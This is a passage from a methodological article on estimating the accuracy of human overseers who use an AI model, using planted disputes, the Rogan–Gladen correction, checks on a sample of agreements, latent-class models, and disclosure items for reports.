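| Real disputes: overturned | 74 of 260 (28.5%) | 130 of 260 (50%) |

The last row alone can't show which arm is more accurate. Adjudicators who overturn 50% of the disputes could be perfect, if the overseer is right in half of them, or they could be guessing at random. The extra 56 overturns in the second arm might be errors in the key that the first arm missed, or correct answers that people rejected because of the rationale. The planted disputes suggest that most were correct answers.

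The arms may also differ in how often adjudicators give no verdict. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), AI advice cut the share of answers in which people suspended judgment by about 16 percentage points. If researchers let the key stand whenever an adjudicator is undecided, the arm without rationales will overturn fewer answers for that reason alone. Researchers should count undecided verdicts separately and choose a rule for them before the trial.

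Planted disputes have precedents. Gull and colleagues hid four defective items among the 30 that each expert reviewed, and the experts rejected the defective ones in all 60 readings. METR measured the opposite error, rejecting acceptable work, by including 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only about 68% of them. Without that comparison, METR would have blamed the AI for rejections that partly reflected the maintainers' strictness.

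### Correcting the score with planted disputes

Planted disputes can also correct the overseer's score. As before, p is the share of real disputes in which the overseer is right. The share that adjudicators overturn, r, is then:

r = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Solving for p gives:

p = (r − b) / (a − b)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to scores given by AI judges.

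In the arm that read rationales, r is 0.50, a is 0.95 and b is 0.30:

p = (0.50 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) = 0.31

The overseer was therefore right in about 80 of the 260 disputes, not 130. Adding 80 to the 740 answers that matched the key gives a score of 82% instead of 87%.

As a check, the other arm's figures give (0.285 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10), which is also 0.31. Both arms included the same disputes, so the two estimates should differ only by chance. A large gap would mean that the planted disputes were a poor match for the real ones in at least one arm.

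This correction removes the average effect of the adjudicators' mistakes but doesn't identify which verdicts were wrong, so researchers can use it to report a score but not to fix the answer key.

### Checking a sample of the agreements

The corrected score is still two points too high, because the overseer and the key share 20 errors that never became disputes.

Researchers can estimate the number of shared errors by checking a random sample of the 740 agreements. If they check 185, a quarter of the total, they should find about five errors. Multiplying by four gives 20, and subtracting these from the score brings it to the true value:

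| Step | Correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the key unchanged | 740 | 74% |
| Count every overturn as correct | 740 + 130 | 87% |
| Correct for the adjudicators' errors | 740 + 80 | 82% |
| Subtract the estimated shared errors | 740 + 80 − 20 | 80% |

The people who check the sample must be very accurate. In the example, a checker who wrongly rejected 3% of the 720 sound agreements would add about 22 false errors to the 20 real ones. Planting some agreements known to be sound and others known to be unsound can show how often checkers make mistakes. It also makes sense to save the slowest and most reliable checks for the sample.

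METR similarly checked its assumption that maintainers would reject all code that had failed a benchmark's tests. It asked maintainers to review a few examples covering 27 programming problems, and they found acceptable code for only one. This supported the assumption, although a sample that small is compatible with a true rate as high as about 19%.

### Sampling error and unrealistic planted disputes

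All of these figures are estimates. With 100 planted disputes of each kind, the 95% confidence interval that Lee and colleagues recommend for the share of disputes in which the overseer is right runs from 16% to 44%. The score could therefore be anywhere from 78% to 85% before any adjustment for shared errors. The number of errors among the 740 agreements is also uncertain. The sample contained five, and the full set could plausibly contain anywhere from 10 to about 40.

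More planted disputes would narrow the first range but require more adjudication. The 200 in the example already add 77% to the work of judging 260 real ones. Lee and colleagues show how to divide a fixed number between the two kinds. Under their rule, there would be about 2.4 times as many disputes in which the key is right as disputes in which it is wrong, because b is harder to estimate here than a.

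The result also becomes less stable as a and b get closer, because the formula divides by the difference between them. If a were 0.60 and b were 0.50, an error of one percentage point in r would change the estimate of p by ten points. When a equals b, the adjudicators' verdicts contain no information about who is right, and the formula is undefined.

A larger sample doesn't help if adjudicators err at different rates on planted disputes than on real ones. The planted disputes don't need the same proportions of right and wrong keys as the real ones, as Lee and colleagues point out, but a and b must be the same for both. Suppose the planted rationales for wrong answers are easy to see through, and adjudicators overturn the key in only 10% of those cases, while the real rate is still 30%. The formula then gives (0.50 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10), or 47%. The overseer is credited with 122 disputes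 instead of 80, and the corrected score is 86%, almost as inflated as the original. If the planted errors in the key are too obvious, a will be too high and the corrected score too low.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how much such rates can vary. An AI judge marked two models' answers to the same biology questions, and the equivalent of a − b was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. In one comparison, using a single set of error rates for both models made the better model look worse, with a confidence interval that excluded the true value. An experiment that compares people with and without an assistant should therefore measure a and b separately for each group.

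Good planted disputes are hard to make. One source is real disputes that researchers later settled by running code or checking a proof. These come with authentic rationales, but they may be easier than disputes that no such check can settle. Researchers can match the planted disputes to the real ones by subject, length and the assistant's confidence, and afterwards ask adjudicators whether they could tell which disputes were planted. They can also recalculate the score with less favorable values of a and b to see whether their conclusion still holds.

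### Estimating accuracy without an adjudicator

Latent-class models require no adjudication. They treat the right answer to each question as unknown and estimate each source's accuracy from how often the sources agree.

Suppose the key, the overseer and a second specialist all answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions. For each of them, define a margin as 2 × accuracy − 1, so that guessing has a margin of 0 and perfect accuracy a margin of 1. If their errors are unrelated, and each is equally accurate whether the right answer is yes or no, then for any two of them:

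2 × agreement rate − 1 = first margin × second margin

Say the key and the overseer agree on 74% of the questions, the key and the specialist on 66%, and the overseer and the specialist on 62%. The left-hand side is then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. As long as all three do better than chance, this is enough to find the overseer's margin:

√(0.48 × 0.24 / 0.32) = 0.6

An overseer with a margin of 0.6 is 80% accurate, which is the correct figure in this example, and nobody had to decide any disputes to get it. Full latent-class models can also estimate separate error rates for questions whose answer is yes and questions whose answer is no.

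The calculation assumes *conditional independence*, meaning that the errors are unrelated for any given right answer. If the specialist used the same assistant as the overseer, the two would share some mistakes and agree more often. An agreement rate of 67% instead of 62% would raise the overseer's estimated accuracy from 80% to 86%, because the calculation counts shared mistakes as evidence that both are right.

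Medical tests often violate the assumption too, for instance because two tests measure the same substance in the blood. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* explains that ignoring this can bias the results. Some models allow for related errors, but the analyst needs to know which sources are related. Hossain and colleagues suggest using a small set of trusted examples to identify the mistakes that AI judges share. That would help here too, but it again requires some questions with known answers.

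### What a report should disclose

Readers can't judge a revised score without knowing how the researchers obtained it. A report on an experiment with adjudicated disputes should therefore include:

- **The scores before and after adjudication**, with the number of agreements, disputes, overturns and undecided verdicts, and any questions the researchers deleted.
- **What adjudicators saw and when.** This covers the key's explanation, the overseer's reasons, the assistant's answer and rationale, and any labels showing who wrote what. If adjudicators gave a verdict before and after reading the rationale, the report should give both.
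- **Who the adjudicators were**, whether they had used the assistant before, and which AI tools they could consult.
- **How the researchers chose the items to re-judge**, and whether they checked any agreements. If they did, the report should state the size of the sample and the number of errors in it.
- **Overturn rates in both directions**, measured on planted disputes separately for each group or arm, with the number of disputes behind each rate and an account of how the researchers made them.
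- **The uncertainty in any corrected score**, including the error from estimating a and b.
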